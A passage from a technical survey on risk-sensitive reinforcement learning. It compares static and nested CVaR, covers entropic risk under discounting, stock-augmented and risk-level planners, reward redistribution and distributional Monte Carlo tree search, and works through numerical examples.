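With gains and losses, an unlucky run usually contains one loss among several gains, so a longer plan has a better static value. Nested CVaR does not offset the loss with the gains. At any level below 0.2, it assigns each step a negative value, so the total falls with every added step. With the survival reward, a failure at any step ruins the whole run. Static CVaR collects the failures from all steps in one tail, which they soon fill. Nested CVaR raises the chance of failure at each step to at most one half, so some chance of survival always remains.

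Static and nested CVaR can differ widely when the risky action is repeated. Suppose an agent chooses once between the safe 5 and the risky action, then repeats that choice every round, without discounting. At a level of 0.05, one round of the risky action has a CVaR of −10.2. The static and nested values stay equal for up to 51 rounds, because until then the runs that include a disaster still fit within the worst 5%. Over 1000 rounds, the nested value is −10,200, while the static value is about 6500, since runs in the worst 5% average about 3.5 disasters each but also include hundreds of ordinary payments of 10. The safe action earns 5000, so the nested agent refuses the risk and the static agent takes it, accepting a 63% chance of at least one disaster. Taking the risk may be right if the owner can absorb the loss and make it good, but if a disaster would destroy the agent, the sum should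 not include later payments.

A loss that few people would plan around can also dominate the nested measure. Gagne and Dayan extend their tree so that a loss of −5 follows four unlikely events in a row, each with probability 0.1, which gives it an overall probability of one in 10,000. In the reweighting form of CVaR, an imaginary opponent may multiply probabilities by up to 1/alpha, and under nested CVaR the opponent may do this at every step. When alpha is 0.1, the opponent can multiply each of the four probabilities by ten, which makes the loss certain. The nested agent therefore accepts a sure −4 to avoid it.

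### Routes around the lava

Gagne and Dayan also simulated an agent that crosses a grid from the bottom left to a goal on the right. A lava pit lies along the bottom row, and moves sometimes go astray, so a direct route is dangerous. All three versions used the same alpha, and the nested planner took the widest detour, going straight to the top, crossing, and coming down at the end.

The static planner took more risk early on and then kept further from the pit, because surviving each step lowers its level and makes it more cautious. For example, with a 5% chance of failure per step and an initial level of 0.3, failures at the first step account for 0.05 of the tail. If the agent survives, its new level is (0.3 − 0.05)/0.95, or about 0.26, and after it survives another step the level is about 0.22.

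In a second grid, the agent could head right for a reward of 3 or quit on the left for −2, and falling off the bottom carried a penalty of 15. Moves to the right were twice as likely to slip downwards. At a level of 0.18, the nested planner quit at once. The fixed planner set out for the goal but turned back if it slipped. The static planner kept going even from the bottom row because this improved its score as judged from the start, although it would have quit if it had started in that row with the same level.

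Gagne and Dayan computed the static routes with a method that tracks a changing risk level. Hau and colleagues later showed that this method can miss the best static plan no matter how finely it divides the risk levels, so the routes may not be the best static ones.

Gagne and Dayan meant these grids partly as future tests of people. For existing data, they used the two-step task, a standard psychology experiment in which each of 200 trials involves two successive choices and a reward whose probability drifts. They fitted models to 792 participants. A model with CVaR fitted slightly better on average than one based on means (368.8 against 371.5 on a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better). It was the better model for 40.2% of participants, many of whom had an estimated alpha below 0.2. In the model without CVaR, some of their caution appeared as slow learning or habit.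 The three versions gave equivalent results on this task, so the task can't show which one people use. The model also treated uncertainty about the reward probabilities as risk, so it doesn't separate a dislike of chance from a dislike of not knowing the odds.

### Why the usual recipe can miss both targets

To avoid risk, agents that learn return distributions usually choose the action with the best CVaR at each step and use the same rule to update their distributions. Lim and Malik (2022), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Policies*, prove that this method can converge to neither the static nor the nested optimum, even when the best policy depends only on the current state.

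The examples are small tasks with a general probability $p$ of bad luck. Here $p = 0.1$, the CVaR level is 0.05 and there is no discounting. In the first task, the agent chooses between a certain 0.02 and a gamble that returns 0 if two unlucky events occur in a row and 1 otherwise. The gamble returns 0 with probability 0.01, so its CVaR is 0.04/0.05 = 0.8, and the recipe selects it. But the gamble's nested value is 0, because bad luck has probability 0.1 at each stage and so fills the entire worst 5% of outcomes. The nested optimum is therefore the certain 0.02, which the recipe does not select.

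In the second task, the agent receives 1 with probability 0.9 and otherwise reaches a state where it must choose between a certain 0.02 and a gamble that returns 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. The recipe evaluates only the remaining return, so it assigns the gamble a CVaR of 0 and selects the certain 0.02. The whole plan then has a static CVaR of 0.02, compared with 0.8 if the agent always gambled in that state.

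Lim and Malik's remedy has the agent track a moving threshold. At the start, the agent picks the action with the best CVaR and sets the threshold $s$ to the alpha-quantile of that action's return. After each reward $r$, it updates the threshold to $(s-r)/\gamma$, so $s$ is always the return still needed to reach the original quantile. It then chooses the action with the smallest expected shortfall below the threshold, $\mathbb{E}[(s-Z)_+]$, which Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR subtracts. The modified distributional Bellman operator uses the same rule to select the next action when it builds the new distributions.

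In the second task, the best plan has a 0.05-quantile of 1. A first reward of 0 leaves the threshold at 1. The gamble falls short of this threshold by 0.1 on average and the certain payment by 0.98, so the agent correctly gambles.

The method stores one distribution per state and action, without a separate one for each threshold. This saves memory, but in general the best static policy needs different distributions for different thresholds. Lim and Malik prove that the new operator leaves the right distributions unchanged when the best policy is unique, depends only on the state, and meets a further condition on the thresholds. It is not known whether repeated updates always reach those distributions. The second task suggests how the updates might fail to reach them. If the stored distributions are already based on the agent taking the certain payment of 0.02, the starting quantile is 0.02,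 and with a threshold that low the certain payment looks best again.

In tests, the modified method did better than the usual recipe. One task had three choices in a row between a reward with mean 1 and standard deviation 1 and a steadier one with mean 0.8 and standard deviation 0.4. At any CVaR level above about 0.63, the best policy that ignores past rewards always chooses the higher mean. But the usual recipe switched to the steadier reward at the last choice whenever the level was below 0.83, because it ignored what the agent had already collected. The modified method also had a higher CVaR when trading options on ten large American stocks, most clearly at low levels. In the Atari game *Asterix*, after 30 million training steps, the usual recipe had a worse CVaR at 0.25 than an agent that maximised the mean.

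### What speaks for each target

Static CVaR is easier to explain, and evaluators usually report it because they can estimate it from a list of total returns. It is harder to optimise, because the agent has to remember either its past rewards or its current risk level.

With nested CVaR, a planner needs only the current state to choose an action. The Bellman equation has an optimal policy that stays the same at every step, and with discounting, repeated updates converge. A tree-search planner can also pass nested values up its tree one level at a time. But Lim and Malik call the measure "hard to interpret", and Delage lists the same drawback. In *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026) say that keeping a Bellman equation over ordinary states means accepting less interpretable criteria.

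Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre (2026) show in *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* that a nested value depends on when the agent learns the outcome as well as on the return distribution. A return of 0 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise has a nested CVaR of 0.8 at level 0.05 if the agent learns the result all at once. If the same return depends on two unlucky events in turn, as in Lim and Malik's first task, the nested CVaR is 0. Because the return distribution is the same in both cases, an evaluator can't determine the nested value from total returns alone, however many are collected.

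Kupper and Schachermayer proved that, under mild conditions, the only risk measures that are time consistent and depend only on the distribution of the total return are entropic risk and its two limiting cases, the mean and the worst case. Beiglböck and colleagues prove that this holds even with two periods. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) notes that only the mean and the worst case remain if the measure must also be coherent. A designer who wants CVaR must therefore give up either consistency without commitment or a score that depends only on the distribution of the total return.

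Zhang and Godin (2026), in *Insights on Time-consistent Deep Hedging under Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures*, compared the two approaches directly in finance. They trained neural networks to trade four bank shares daily to offset the risk of having sold a one-year option on them, priced at about $12. Over 10,000 simulated years, the static agent's final result had a CVaR of −4.16 at a level of 0.05, compared with −5.37 to −4.84 for six versions of the nested agent. The nested agents also lost about 1.1 on average, while the static agent gained 0.2.

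The nested agents did better than the static agent when Zhang and Godin tested the same agents on options with less time left. With two months to go, the static agent's CVaR was −4.63 and the nested agents' ranged from −3.68 to −3.58. The static agents also had the better full-year CVaR at levels of 0.075 and 0.025. At 0.01, where few training samples reach the tail, some nested agents beat the static one even over the full year, which Zhang and Godin suggest may reflect unstable training. The agents' state left out their cash balance, so the static agent could not fully adjust to past gains and losses. A static planner with that information might do better.

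Static risk is the natural target if an owner will judge the agent on complete runs and can trust it to carry out its plan. Nested risk makes more sense if someone may stop, inspect or replan the task partway through, or if the transition probabilities may be wrong at every step. Nested risk needs an alpha much closer to 1 than static risk does, because the opponent multiplies probabilities at every step and the effect compounds.

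### How discounting changes caution

Entropic risk avoids the conflict between static and nested evaluation only if the agent doesn't discount. With discounting, a reward $X$ that arrives $t$ steps later satisfies

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(\gamma^t X) = \gamma^t\, \mathrm{ERM}_{\beta\gamma^t}(X)$$

so the agent treats it with a smaller coefficient of caution, $\beta\gamma^t$. A distant disaster loses weight twice, once because discounting shrinks the loss and again because the agent is less averse to what remains.

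For instance, with a discount factor of 0.9 and β = 0.01, an agent refuses the risky action today, but its static plan is to accept the same action if the choice comes 13 or more steps later, when the coefficient has fallen below the crossover of about 0.0026. If the agent recalculates from scratch at that point, it refuses again. Jonnalagadda, Namboori and colleagues (2026) analyse the nested alternative, which keeps β the same at every step, in *Beyond Expectation*. They prove that its updates converge to a single best value, but for a cautious agent this value is lower than the static one. The gap shrinks roughly in proportion to β when β is small.

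CVaR's risk level, by contrast, doesn't need to fade with the discount factor, because CVaR is positively homogeneous. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) proves that under smooth, increasing utilities with bounded curvature, the best policy becomes risk-neutral in the distant future. The paper uses this result to simplify endless tasks by having the agent plan cautiously up to some horizon and maximise the mean beyond it. For entropic risk, the loss from this shortcut is at most $d^2\beta\Delta^2/8$, where $d$ is the discount at the horizon and $\Delta$ is the range of the returns. For a designer who fears a late catastrophe, it matters that this bound is small because discounting has already reduced the catastrophe's weight.

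Moghimi and colleagues also allow other kinds of discounting. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward's value falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly, so someone may prefer $1 today to $1.10 tomorrow but choose the $1.10 if both payments are pushed back a year. An agent with these preferences can keep to its original plan only if its policy accounts for how much time has passed. On 50 Atari games, an agent built this way earned more than a time-inconsistent baseline in 39, with a median improvement of 18%. Because the comparison isolates the effect of consistency over time, it is not evidence about caution.

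Their wealth-management simulation does combine the two. An investor could buy one goal halfway through for 100 or another at the end for 150. When the later goal was worth twice as much, investors with hyperbolic discounting bought the early one far more often than those with ordinary discounting. The difference was smaller among risk-averse investors, who tended to buy a goal as soon as they could afford it.

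## Can an agent find the best policy for the worst outcomes of a whole plan?

A planner that knows its MDP can find the policy with the best static CVaR, but in general only if its state includes some information about the past. Adding the reward collected so far works. Many papers added the remaining risk level instead, until a counterexample published in 2023 showed that this method can give the wrong answer.

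### What backward planning can optimise

The usual way to find a good policy is to work backwards from the last step, keeping the best action in each state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* proves that, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and no discounting, the only continuous objectives this method can always optimize are the mean, the exponential utilities, and any others that produce the same rankings.

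The proof uses the independence and translation properties. Each update mixes the distributions of several possible next states, so the objective must satisfy independence, and a continuous objective that does so ranks distributions by the average of some utility function $f$. The update also adds a reward $c$ to every return, so the objective needs the translation property too. The shifted function must therefore rank gambles exactly as the original does, which requires

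$$f(x+c) = a(c)\,f(x) + b(c)$$

with $a(c)$ positive. Among continuous increasing functions, only straight lines and exponentials satisfy this equation for every $c$. Quantiles fall outside the theorem because they can jump when the distribution changes slightly, but they violate independence, so backward planning can't optimise them either.

An ordinary Bellman equation with one number per state can optimise the mean exactly, and Howard and Matheson published the exponential version in 1972. Storing whole distributions therefore doesn't let a planner optimise any other objectives exactly unless it also changes the state.

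### Same state, different best action

A two-step example shows why the agent needs to know its past losses as well as its current state. The agent first loses 20 with probability 0.04 and otherwise loses nothing. Either way, it then reaches the same state and chooses between the safe action, which returns 5, and the risky action, which has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of −1000 as before. The objective is to maximize static CVaR at a level of 0.05, without discounting.

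| Choice after losing 20 | Choice after losing nothing | CVaR of the total at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −11 |
| Safe | Risky | −29.4 |
| Risky | Risky | −26.2 |
| Risky | Safe | −7.8 |

The best policy takes the risk only after the loss. A backward planner can't find this policy because the situations with and without the loss look identical to it. It compares a CVaR of 5 for the safe action with −10.2 for the risky one, so it always chooses the safe action and ends up with −11 overall.

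After the loss, every possible total is among the worst 5% of outcomes, so only the average within that branch matters. The agent should then take the risky action, because its mean of 8.99 is higher than the safe action's 5. If the agent has lost nothing, a disaster would add a very bad outcome to the worst 5%, so it should take the safe action.

An owner may find this policy alarming, because the agent responds to a loss by accepting a chance of −1000. Static CVaR favours the policy because the probability at the start of a loss followed by a disaster is only one in 25,000. A better algorithm would not remove this behaviour, but lowering the risk level below about 0.008 would, because the best policy then takes the safe action after the loss too.

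### Adding the stock and searching for a threshold

The agent can tell the two situations apart if its state includes its stock, the reward it has collected so far. It still needs an objective that it can optimise step by step, and Rockafellar and Uryasev's threshold formula for CVaR provides one. If $G^\pi$ is the total return under policy $\pi$, then

$$\max_\pi \mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G^\pi) = \max_z \Bigl\{ z - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\min_\pi \mathbb{E}\bigl[(z - G^\pi)_+\bigr] \Bigr\}$$

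The planner maximises over both the policy and the threshold $z$, so it can optimise them in either order. For a fixed threshold, it only has to minimise the average shortfall below $z$. This is an ordinary expected-utility problem, which backward planning can solve once the state includes the stock.

In 2011, Bäuerle and Ott used this approach to reduce the CVaR problem to an ordinary MDP with a larger state, in *Markov Decision Processes with Average-Value-at-Risk Criteria*. Their result covers both tasks with a fixed number of steps and endless discounted ones. In terms of rewards, the method has four steps:

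1. Choose a threshold $z$ and start the stock at $-z$ instead of 0.
2. After each reward $r$, change the stock from $c$ to $(c+r)/\gamma$. A negative stock shows how much the agent still needs to reach the threshold. Dividing by $\gamma$ allows for the fact that later rewards count for less.
3. For every combination of state and stock, find the action that leads to the smallest expected shortfall.
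4. Repeat for other starting stocks, calculate the expression in braces for each threshold, and keep the best.

For the two-step example, the search gives these results:

| Threshold | Choice after losing 20 | Choice after losing nothing | Expected shortfall | Score at level 0.05 | Score at level 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | Safe | Safe | 0 | −15 | −15 |
| −10 | Risky | Safe | 0.0404 | −10.8 | −10.1 |
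| 0 | Risky | Safe | 0.4404 | −8.8 | −0.9 |
| 5 | Risky | Safe | 0.6404 | −7.8 | 3.7 |
| 10 | Risky | Risky | 1.81 | −26.2 | 6.4 |

With a threshold of 5, an agent that has lost 20 still needs 25. The safe action would leave it 20 short and the risky one 16.01 short on average, so it takes the risky action. An agent that has lost nothing needs only 5, so it takes the safe action, which provides exactly that. This policy scores −7.8, the best CVaR in the previous table.

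The expected shortfalls don't depend on the risk level, so once the planner has them, it can find the best policy for any level by recalculating only the scores. At a risk level of 0.5, the best threshold is 10 and the agent always takes the risky action.

At the 0.05 level, the score has a second, lower peak at a threshold of 10. A search that starts nearby and only moves to higher scores could stop there, with a CVaR of −26.2, so the planner should check the whole range of thresholds.

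Lim and Malik's moving threshold is the stock with its sign reversed, but Bäuerle and Ott's method also stores a separate value for every level of the stock. It needs this larger table to guarantee an optimal policy.

### Combining stock with return distributions

Ávila Pires and colleagues combine the stock with what they call distributional dynamic programming, planning methods that pass whole return distributions backwards. For every state and stock, the planner adds the stock to each possible future return and chooses the action whose resulting distribution scores best. They study which objectives this method can optimise.

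An objective has to meet two conditions. First, if one set of return distributions scores at least as well as another from every starting point, it must still do so when the starting point is random. Second, multiplying every return by the discount factor must not reverse a preference. If an objective fails either condition, an agent will act badly in some task even if it has the optimal distributions and picks the best-scoring action at every step. For endless tasks, the convergence proof also requires that the score change by no more than a fixed multiple of the Wasserstein distance between distributions, but it is not known whether this third condition is necessary.

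| Goal | Fixed number of steps, no discounting | Fixed number of steps, with discounting | Endless, with discounting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest mean | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest expected shortfall below a threshold | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest average distance from a target | yes | yes | yes |
| Smallest average squared distance from a target | yes | yes | no guarantee |
| Highest chance of beating a threshold | yes | yes | can fail |
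| Highest chance of beating a threshold by a fixed margin | yes | no guarantee | no guarantee |

The failure in the fifth row occurs when an agent keeps postponing its reward. Suppose an agent can either wait, for a reward of 0, or collect a reward of 1 and finish, and its only goal is a total reward above 0. Collecting at any time achieves the goal, so waiting one more step never seems worse than collecting now, and the agent can wait forever without achieving the goal.

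CVaR fails the first condition, so adding the stock isn't enough if the agent scores each action directly by CVaR. In the two-step example, after losing 20, the safe action would give a total of −15 and the risky action's total would have a CVaR of −30.2. The agent would choose the safe action and miss the best plan. It has to minimise the shortfall and search over thresholds instead.

Ávila Pires and colleagues also show that the method from the debt example, which rewards each change in utility, usually works for expected utilities that pass these tests. A planner then needs only means, so optimising CVaR requires the stock but not the stored distributions. Distributions let a planner optimise a few goals that cannot be expressed as a reward. Under one such goal, any chance of a negative total is equally unacceptable, whether it is one in two or one in a million. A planner with the stock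 and full distributions can optimise this goal when the task has a fixed number of steps and no discounting.

### Asking one agent for different results

Ávila Pires and colleagues tested these ideas with a neural network called DηN, a version of the quantile network QR-DQN that also takes the stock as an input. Changing the starting stock gives the same trained agent a different target. On a 4-by-4 grid with a reward of 2 in one corner and −1 in another, the agent averaged a discounted return of 6.95 when the target was 7, and −7.87 when the target was −8.

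The CVaR experiment used another small grid, in which the agent could finish in a safe corner for a reward of 1 or a risky corner for 3. To reach the risky corner, it had to enter a square that gave a reward of −2 half the time. The agent went to the safe corner at low risk levels and to the risky one more often as the level rose. The grid had no rare disaster, and it tested caution over a small difference in returns. With a discount factor of 0.997, the risky route's bad outcome was a return of about 0.988, barely below the safe corner's 0.994.

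Some runs ended with a return of 0, a bad result at any risk level. Ávila Pires and colleagues attribute these failures to errors in the estimated returns. If the agent wrongly expects every action to reach the threshold, all actions look equally good and it picks at random. While it wanders, dividing by the discount factor makes its negative stock more negative, until no future reward can offset it.

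In another grid, the agent could finish in three steps and lose about 6 in reward, or take longer and avoid the loss. When told to finish quickly while keeping its total reward above −7, it averaged 3.40 steps with a penalty weight of 50 on any shortfall and 5.97 steps with a weight of 500. An ideal agent would have taken three steps in both cases. Ávila Pires and colleagues suggest that the larger weight magnified small errors in the estimated shortfall. A threshold search for CVaR could have the same problem at low risk levels, because it divides the estimated shortfall by alpha.

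The Atari game *Pong* was a larger test. The agent gains a point when the ball gets past its opponent and loses one when the ball gets past its own paddle. With a target discounted score of 2, DηN averaged 1.90, and with a target of −4, it averaged −3.97. With a target of 4, it reached only 2.26, probably because the training data contained too few high scores.

Ávila Pires and colleagues could not get these *Pong* results without a technique they call stock editing. The game behaves the same way whatever the agent's stock, so they could take recorded play, substitute a different starting stock, and recalculate the later stocks. They also cut games from 30 minutes to 25 seconds, because discounting meant that later points had little effect on the total.

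### The rival method: tracking the remaining risk level

The risk level was an attractive alternative to the stock because it always lies between 0 and 1, while the stock can take a huge range of values. Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015) built a planner around the risk level in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, using the reweighting form of CVaR, in which an imaginary opponent makes bad outcomes more likely.

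They first showed that static CVaR equals the worst average return an opponent can cause by multiplying the probabilities at every step, if the product of the multipliers along any run cannot exceed 1/alpha. At a level of 0.05 the limit is 20, so an opponent that makes one event ten times as likely can multiply the probability of the rest of that run by at most two.

The remaining risk level keeps track of this budget. Written for rewards, their equation for the value of state $s$ at level $y$ is

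$$V(s,y) = \max_a \Bigl[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \min_{\xi} \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\xi(s')\,V\bigl(s',\, y\,\xi(s')\bigr) \Bigr]$$

The opponent multiplies the probability of each next state by $\xi(s')$, which may be at most $1/y$, and the new probabilities must add up to 1. If the opponent doubles the probability of a state, the agent's level doubles there, so the opponent can change later probabilities less.

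Chow and colleagues claimed that solving this equation gives the best static CVaR and a policy that achieves it for every starting level at once. Because the level varies continuously, they used a grid of levels and interpolated between them. Other researchers extended the method and applied it to motion planning for automated vehicles.

Hau and colleagues refuted the claim with an example that has only one decision. An agent starts in state A or state B with equal probability. In A, it can choose a guaranteed reward of 0 or a gamble that yields −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In B, it receives 10. The risk level is 0.5.

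| Choice in state A | Possible returns from the start | CVaR at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain 0 | 0 (probability 0.5), 10 (0.5) | 0 |
| Gamble | −50 (probability 0.2), 10 (0.5), 100 (0.3) | −14 |

The best possible CVaR is therefore 0. To compute the recursion's value, let $\zeta$ be the probability that the opponent gives to state A. In this example, $\zeta$ can be anything from 0 to 1 and is also the remaining risk level in A. If the agent takes the certain 0, its average under the new probabilities is $10 - 10\zeta$. If it gambles, the value is the larger of $10 - 60\zeta$ and $90\zeta - 50$.

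The agent actually commits to a policy first, and the opponent then responds. The opponent sets $\zeta$ to 1 against the certain 0, for a value of 0, and to 0.4 against the gamble, for a value of −14. The recursion reverses the order, so the opponent chooses $\zeta$ first and the agent picks its best reply. The agent picks the certain 0 when $\zeta$ is below 0.6 and the gamble when it is above. The opponent's best choice is then 0.6, and the recursion returns a CVaR of 4, which no policy can achieve.

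A finer grid can't fix this, because 4 is already the exact solution to the problem the planner solves, which differs from the original problem. Swapping two maximisations, as in the threshold search, never changes the answer, but swapping a maximum and a minimum may. The policy can also be wrong. At a remaining level of 0.6, the two actions in A tie, and if the planner breaks the tie in favour of the gamble, the agent gets −14 instead of the calculated 4.

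The recursion is correct when the policy is fixed in advance, because the agent then has no choices left to make. In the example, it gives 0 for always taking the certain 0 and −14 for always gambling. Hau and colleagues suggest that researchers may have missed the error because the recursion works for fixed policies. They also showed that a similar recursion for entropic value at risk can give the wrong value even for a fixed policy. A version for ordinary value at risk does find the best policy, because it maximises over the ways of dividing the risk level and so never has to swap a maximum and a minimum.

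### Why the remaining level misleads the agent

Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, attribute the failure to a mismatch between the levels assumed in the recursion and the actions the agent takes. In the example above, suppose the agent's policy in state A is to take the certain 0 at levels up to 0.6 and gamble at higher ones. The agent starts at 0.5, reaches A with a level of 0.6, and takes the 0. The actual worst reweighting of this behaviour puts all the probability on A, but that would raise the level there to 1, where the policy would gamble for an average of 40. The recursion therefore counts this reweighting as good for the agent, so its opponent avoids it.

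Godbout and Durand prove that the recursion gives the correct value for a policy exactly when some assignment of levels to histories avoids every conflict of this kind. The levels must match the worst reweighting of complete runs, obey the opponent's limits at each step, and lead the policy to the actions it takes. When no such assignment exists, the recursion overestimates the policy's CVaR, which makes the policy look safer than it is. A policy that ignores the remaining level takes the same actions at every level, so it can't create a conflict.

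Godbout and Durand also rule out a single policy that is optimal for every starting level. In another small task from Hau and colleagues' work, the best plans for starting levels of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 all reach the same state with a remaining level of 0.5, but each needs a different action there, so no rule based only on the state and the remaining level can satisfy all three.

They recommend training a separate policy for each target level, but planners that track the stock don't need to. In the two-step example, the levels 0.05 and 0.5 lead to different thresholds, so the agent reaches the final choice with different stocks and can act differently.

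### Giving the agent a reward at every step

Bäuerle and Ott's method finds the right policy but gives a learning agent little guidance. The shortfall depends on the final total, so the agent receives no reward until the end. In an endless task, that reward never comes, and the Bellman equation has no reward term. It only sets the current value equal to $\gamma$ times the best average value at the next step, so a planner that starts by guessing 0 everywhere never changes its guess. The correct values grow without limit as the stock falls, and updates are guaranteed to reach them only if the starting guesses have a particular shape. A learning agent, especially one that uses a neural network, can't easily guarantee that shape.

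Muni, Taboga and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity*, solve both problems by rewarding the agent for every change in its shortfall. If the stock is $c$ and the agent receives an ordinary reward $r$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r = (-c)_+ - (-c-r)_+$$

which is the shortfall before the step minus the shortfall after it. The value of a state and stock is then

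$$v(s,c) = \max_a \Bigl\{ \tilde r + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\; v\Bigl(s',\, \frac{c+r}{\gamma}\Bigr) \Bigr\}$$

In the two-step example with a threshold of 5, the agent starts with a stock of −5. If it loses 20, its shortfall rises from 5 to 25, for a new reward of −20. If it then takes the risky action and receives 10, its shortfall falls to 15, for a new reward of 10. The new rewards add up to −10, which is the starting shortfall of 5 minus the final shortfall of 15. Bäuerle and Ott's version would give the agent nothing until the end, then −15. The two totals always differ by the starting shortfall, which the agent can't change, so the same policy maximises both.

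With discounting, the shortfall after one step equals $\gamma$ times the shortfall at the start of the next, so the terms in between again cancel. Ávila Pires and colleagues' general procedure for turning utilities into rewards gives the same reward. Muni and colleagues also prove that the method converges, bound its error, and provide a learning algorithm with its own guarantee.

They prove that updates with this equation are a contraction and converge to the right values from any bounded starting guess. The planner also needs to track the stock only within a limited range. If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in absolute value, it can treat any stock beyond $\pm r_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ as if it were at the nearer limit.

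A computer still has to put the stock on a grid. When no reward is positive, rounding the stock down at every step gives an estimate of the best CVaR that is never too high, and rounding up gives one that is never too low. In an endless task, a designer can meet this condition by subtracting a constant from every reward, which doesn't change which policy is best. With a grid spacing of $\Delta$, each estimate is within

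$$\frac{\gamma\,\Delta}{(1-\gamma)\,\alpha}$$

of the best CVaR. The policy from the rounded-down version is guaranteed to do at least as well as its own estimate, so its errors, unlike those of the risk-level recursion, are on the safe side.

This guarantee requires many stock values per state when losses are large. For example, in an endless task with the same range of rewards as the risky action, a discount factor of 0.9 and a level of 0.05, guaranteeing an error of at most 1 would take about 3.6 million stock values per state.

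When the agent doesn't know the transition probabilities, Muni and colleagues use a form of Q-learning, which updates its estimates after each observed step. The next stock can be calculated from the current one, so a single step can update the estimates for every stock on the grid. The estimates converge to the planner's values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and its updates shrink at a suitable rate.

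They tested both versions on a grid where a robot had to reach a goal without entering craters. Each move cost 1, a crater cost 10, and moves sometimes didn't go in the intended direction. With 5,000 stock values, one training run provided policies for every risk level alpha from 0.01 to 1. At lower alphas, the robot took a longer route and entered fewer craters. Both versions had a better CVaR than a risk-neutral policy when alpha was small. The two versions' results differed slightly for alphas between 0.5 and 0.6, where the robot switched routes and the learned policy's results varied more.

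The experiments stored every state and stock in a table, so they don't show how well a neural network would learn from the new rewards. Muni and colleagues expect a network to handle a continuous stock without a grid, but their error bounds and convergence proof for Q-learning apply only to the tabular method.

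## How does tree search use return distributions, and does it avoid more disasters?

The planners for static CVaR need an entry for every combination of state and stock level, and many problems have too many states for that. Monte Carlo tree search plans only from the current state and concentrates its simulations on the futures that look best so far, which focuses computation on the most important states (Santos, Silvestrin and colleagues, 2026, *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search*). It also needs only a simulator, not a full list of probabilities.

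### Four steps, repeated thousands of times

The search tree starts at the current state. Each available action is an edge, and each edge leads to the states that chance may produce next. Hayes, Reymond and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search*, divide the search into four steps:

1. **Selection:** the planner moves down the tree, choosing an action at each state, until it reaches a state it hasn't explored.
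2. **Expansion:** it adds that state to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** it plays on from there with a simple policy, often a random one, and adds up the rewards.
4. **Backpropagation:** it goes back up the path and updates the statistics of every edge it used.

The planner repeats these steps until its time runs out, then recommends the action with the best statistic. In UCT, the standard version, the statistic is the average return, and the selection step picks the action with the highest value of

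$$\text{average return} + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}$$

where $T$ is the number of visits to the state, $T_a$ is the number of times the planner has tried the action there, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is an exploration bonus, which keeps the planner from dismissing an action after a few unlucky trials. With enough simulations, UCT estimates the risky action at 8.99 and recommends it over the safe 5.

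### What each edge stores

Trinh and colleagues replace the average on each edge with a distribution, and they offer two versions. CATSO (Categorical Thompson Sampling with Optimism) uses a grid of values, and PATSO (Particle Thompson Sampling with Optimism) uses adjustable ones. In both, a visit to an edge adds one number to its distribution:

$$\bar Q = r + \gamma\,\hat V(s')$$

Each sample stored on an edge is the reward the planner has just observed plus the discounted value it currently assigns to the next state. The edge therefore stores a distribution of one-step results, not of complete returns. Anything that may go wrong later is already summarized in the single number $\hat V(s')$.

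In the earlier example, a first step earned 2 and led to the safe action with probability 0.6 and the risky one with probability 0.4. The complete return distribution therefore included −898. At an alpha of 0.05, the edge in the search tree converges instead to two values, 6.5 and 2 + 0.9 × (−10.2) = −7.18. Its CVaR is −7.18, while the static CVaR of the complete return is about −0.74. An owner inspecting this edge could not tell that a loss of 898 was possible, or how likely it was.

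CATSO gives each grid value, or atom, a counter that starts at 1. Each new result adds 1 to the counter of the nearest atom, and an atom's probability is its share of the total count. The starting counts can matter a great deal when losses are large and alpha is small. For example, suppose the grid has 101 atoms from −1000 to 10, and the risky action returns 10 in 999 trials and −1000 in one. The counters then give a CVaR at 0.05 of about −737, although the true value is −10.2. This happens because the 99 atoms between the two results keep their starting counts, which give probability to returns that never occurred. The error falls to 1 only after about a million trials.

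PATSO has no starting counts. It stores each distinct result as a weighted particle, and for the same 1000 trials it gives exactly −10.2. The number of particles can grow with every visit, so the practical version caps it. When an edge reaches the cap, the planner merges the two closest neighbours into their weighted average. A single particle at −1000 is far from the others, so it usually isn't merged, whereas the quantile method with 200 equally likely atoms would lose it.

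### How the planners choose and pass values upward

During the search, both planners use Thompson sampling, a method in which an agent draws a plausible guess at random and acts as if it were true. For each action, the planner draws a new set of probabilities for the stored values. The draws stay close to the stored probabilities on edges with many visits and vary more on edges with few. The planner then picks the action with the highest

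$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{drawn distribution}) + C\,\frac{T^{1/4}}{\sqrt{T_a}}$$

With the 1000 trials above, the probability of disaster that PATSO draws averages 0.001 but is often much lower. In about 22% of draws, it is low enough for the risky action's CVaR at 0.05 to exceed 5, so the planner keeps trying the risky action occasionally.

The second term is again an exploration bonus, but it grows faster with the number of visits to the state than UCT's. If $C$ is 2 and the planner has visited a state 10,000 times, an action it has tried 100 times gets a bonus of 2, and one it has tried 9900 times gets about 0.2. The planner needs this extra exploration because the values on an edge keep changing while it learns about the states below.

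To pass a value upward, the planner computes the CVaR of each edge from the stored probabilities and averages these scores, weighted by visits:

$$\hat V(s) = \sum_a \frac{T_{s,a}}{T_s}\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\text{distribution stored for } a)$$

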